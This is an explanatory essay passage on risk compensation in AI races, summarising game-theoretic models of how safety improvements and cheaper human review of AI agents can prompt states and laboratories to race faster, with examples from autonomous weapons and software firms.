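Reducing the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 15% would make each use about a third safer, but it would make the whole race four times as dangerous because both states would stop waiting. Further improvements would then reduce the total risk, since both states would already be using their most powerful versions. Even at a 5% risk per use, the race in this example would be slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

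These totals are for the safest outcome in which neither state would gain by changing its own strategy, but rivals might not reach that outcome. The sudden jumps also arise partly because each state has only a few options. With more options, states might become bolder more gradually.

Enmity never makes the race safer, but when it is high, better safety is more likely to reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals may already be using the most powerful versions of their AI, so they have less restraint left to give up.

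Stafford and colleagues apply this to human oversight of weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly because they fear dreadful mistakes without a human in the loop. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade a government to field them while substantial risks remain. Cheap remote supervision could persuade a government too, if commanders accepted it as a substitute for a person who approves each attack.

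### How much of the gain rivals give back

Economists call this risk compensation, which means that people use a safer thing more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single AI laboratory and shows that better safety can lower the chance of survival even without a rival, if the laboratory always has something more to gain from greater capability. Nobody would fly if aeroplanes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly. A racing driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong compensation.

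The software company could respond in the same way. Without review, each change causes an average loss of $100. Reviewers who catch 60% of serious errors reduce that to $40. If the company then trusts the agent with work that is two and a half times as risky, the average loss returns to $100, and the company is also paying for the reviews. A smaller increase in risk would keep the average loss below $100.

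Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds a partial offset in a model of three AI laboratories. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. In the starting scenario, the laboratories spend half of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and presents it as an illustration, not an estimate.

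If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the laboratories would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

A rule that bound all three laboratories to the pace that is best for them jointly would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month adds 33 times as much safety as it would need to under the common rule. By this reckoning, reducing the delay that safety requires would help but can't replace a limit on speed. The size of the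 difference depends heavily on Gan's assumptions about how fast the laboratories race, because he chose the strength of the competition to fit that speed.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* and Gan's model reach different conclusions about whether better safety can make things worse overall. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which competition can erase the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The post describes a net increase in risk as an unlikely edge case that needs quite restrictive assumptions. For decisions that a company can adjust gradually, such as how much work to give an agent, the best default assumption seems to be that competition offsets only part of the safety gain. A net increase in risk is more plausible for an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether an army fields an autonomous weapon.

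The kind of safety improvement matters too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the risk beyond the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

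An improvement that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research therefore encourages racing, while one that speeds up safety research favours restraint. In human oversight, an emergency stop that limits the damage from unreviewed work might encourage racing, and a tool that lets reviewers keep up with the agents might favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms restrain themselves less easily when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they learn later.

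### When a small cost survives

The effect of a small delay depends on how much a small lead improves a laboratory's chance of winning. In Gan's starting scenario, a month's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three equal laboratories spends an extra month on human review, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. Its managers might accept that for a real improvement in safety. If the first laboratory to finish always won the prize, the same month would cut its chance to zero. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

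A firm can keep paying a small remaining cost indefinitely if it recovers the money through avoided losses or from customers who pay for reviewed work. It can also do so if every competitor has to pay the same cost, as airlines have to pay for a second pilot. Otherwise, the cost can still last for decades if growth is slow, customers don't switch easily and managers don't copy one another. That would give engineers time to reduce the cost further, and legislators time to impose it on every firm.

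Human review that adds even a small cost is unlikely to survive where AI-run firms double in size every few months and compete on price to sell the same service, while people outside the firms bear the losses. In a winner-takes-all race, it may not last even one round, because a competitor that is behind has a strong reason to skip it. Making review cheaper and faster helps in both cases, but a firm that cuts its review from a week to a day can still lose the race.
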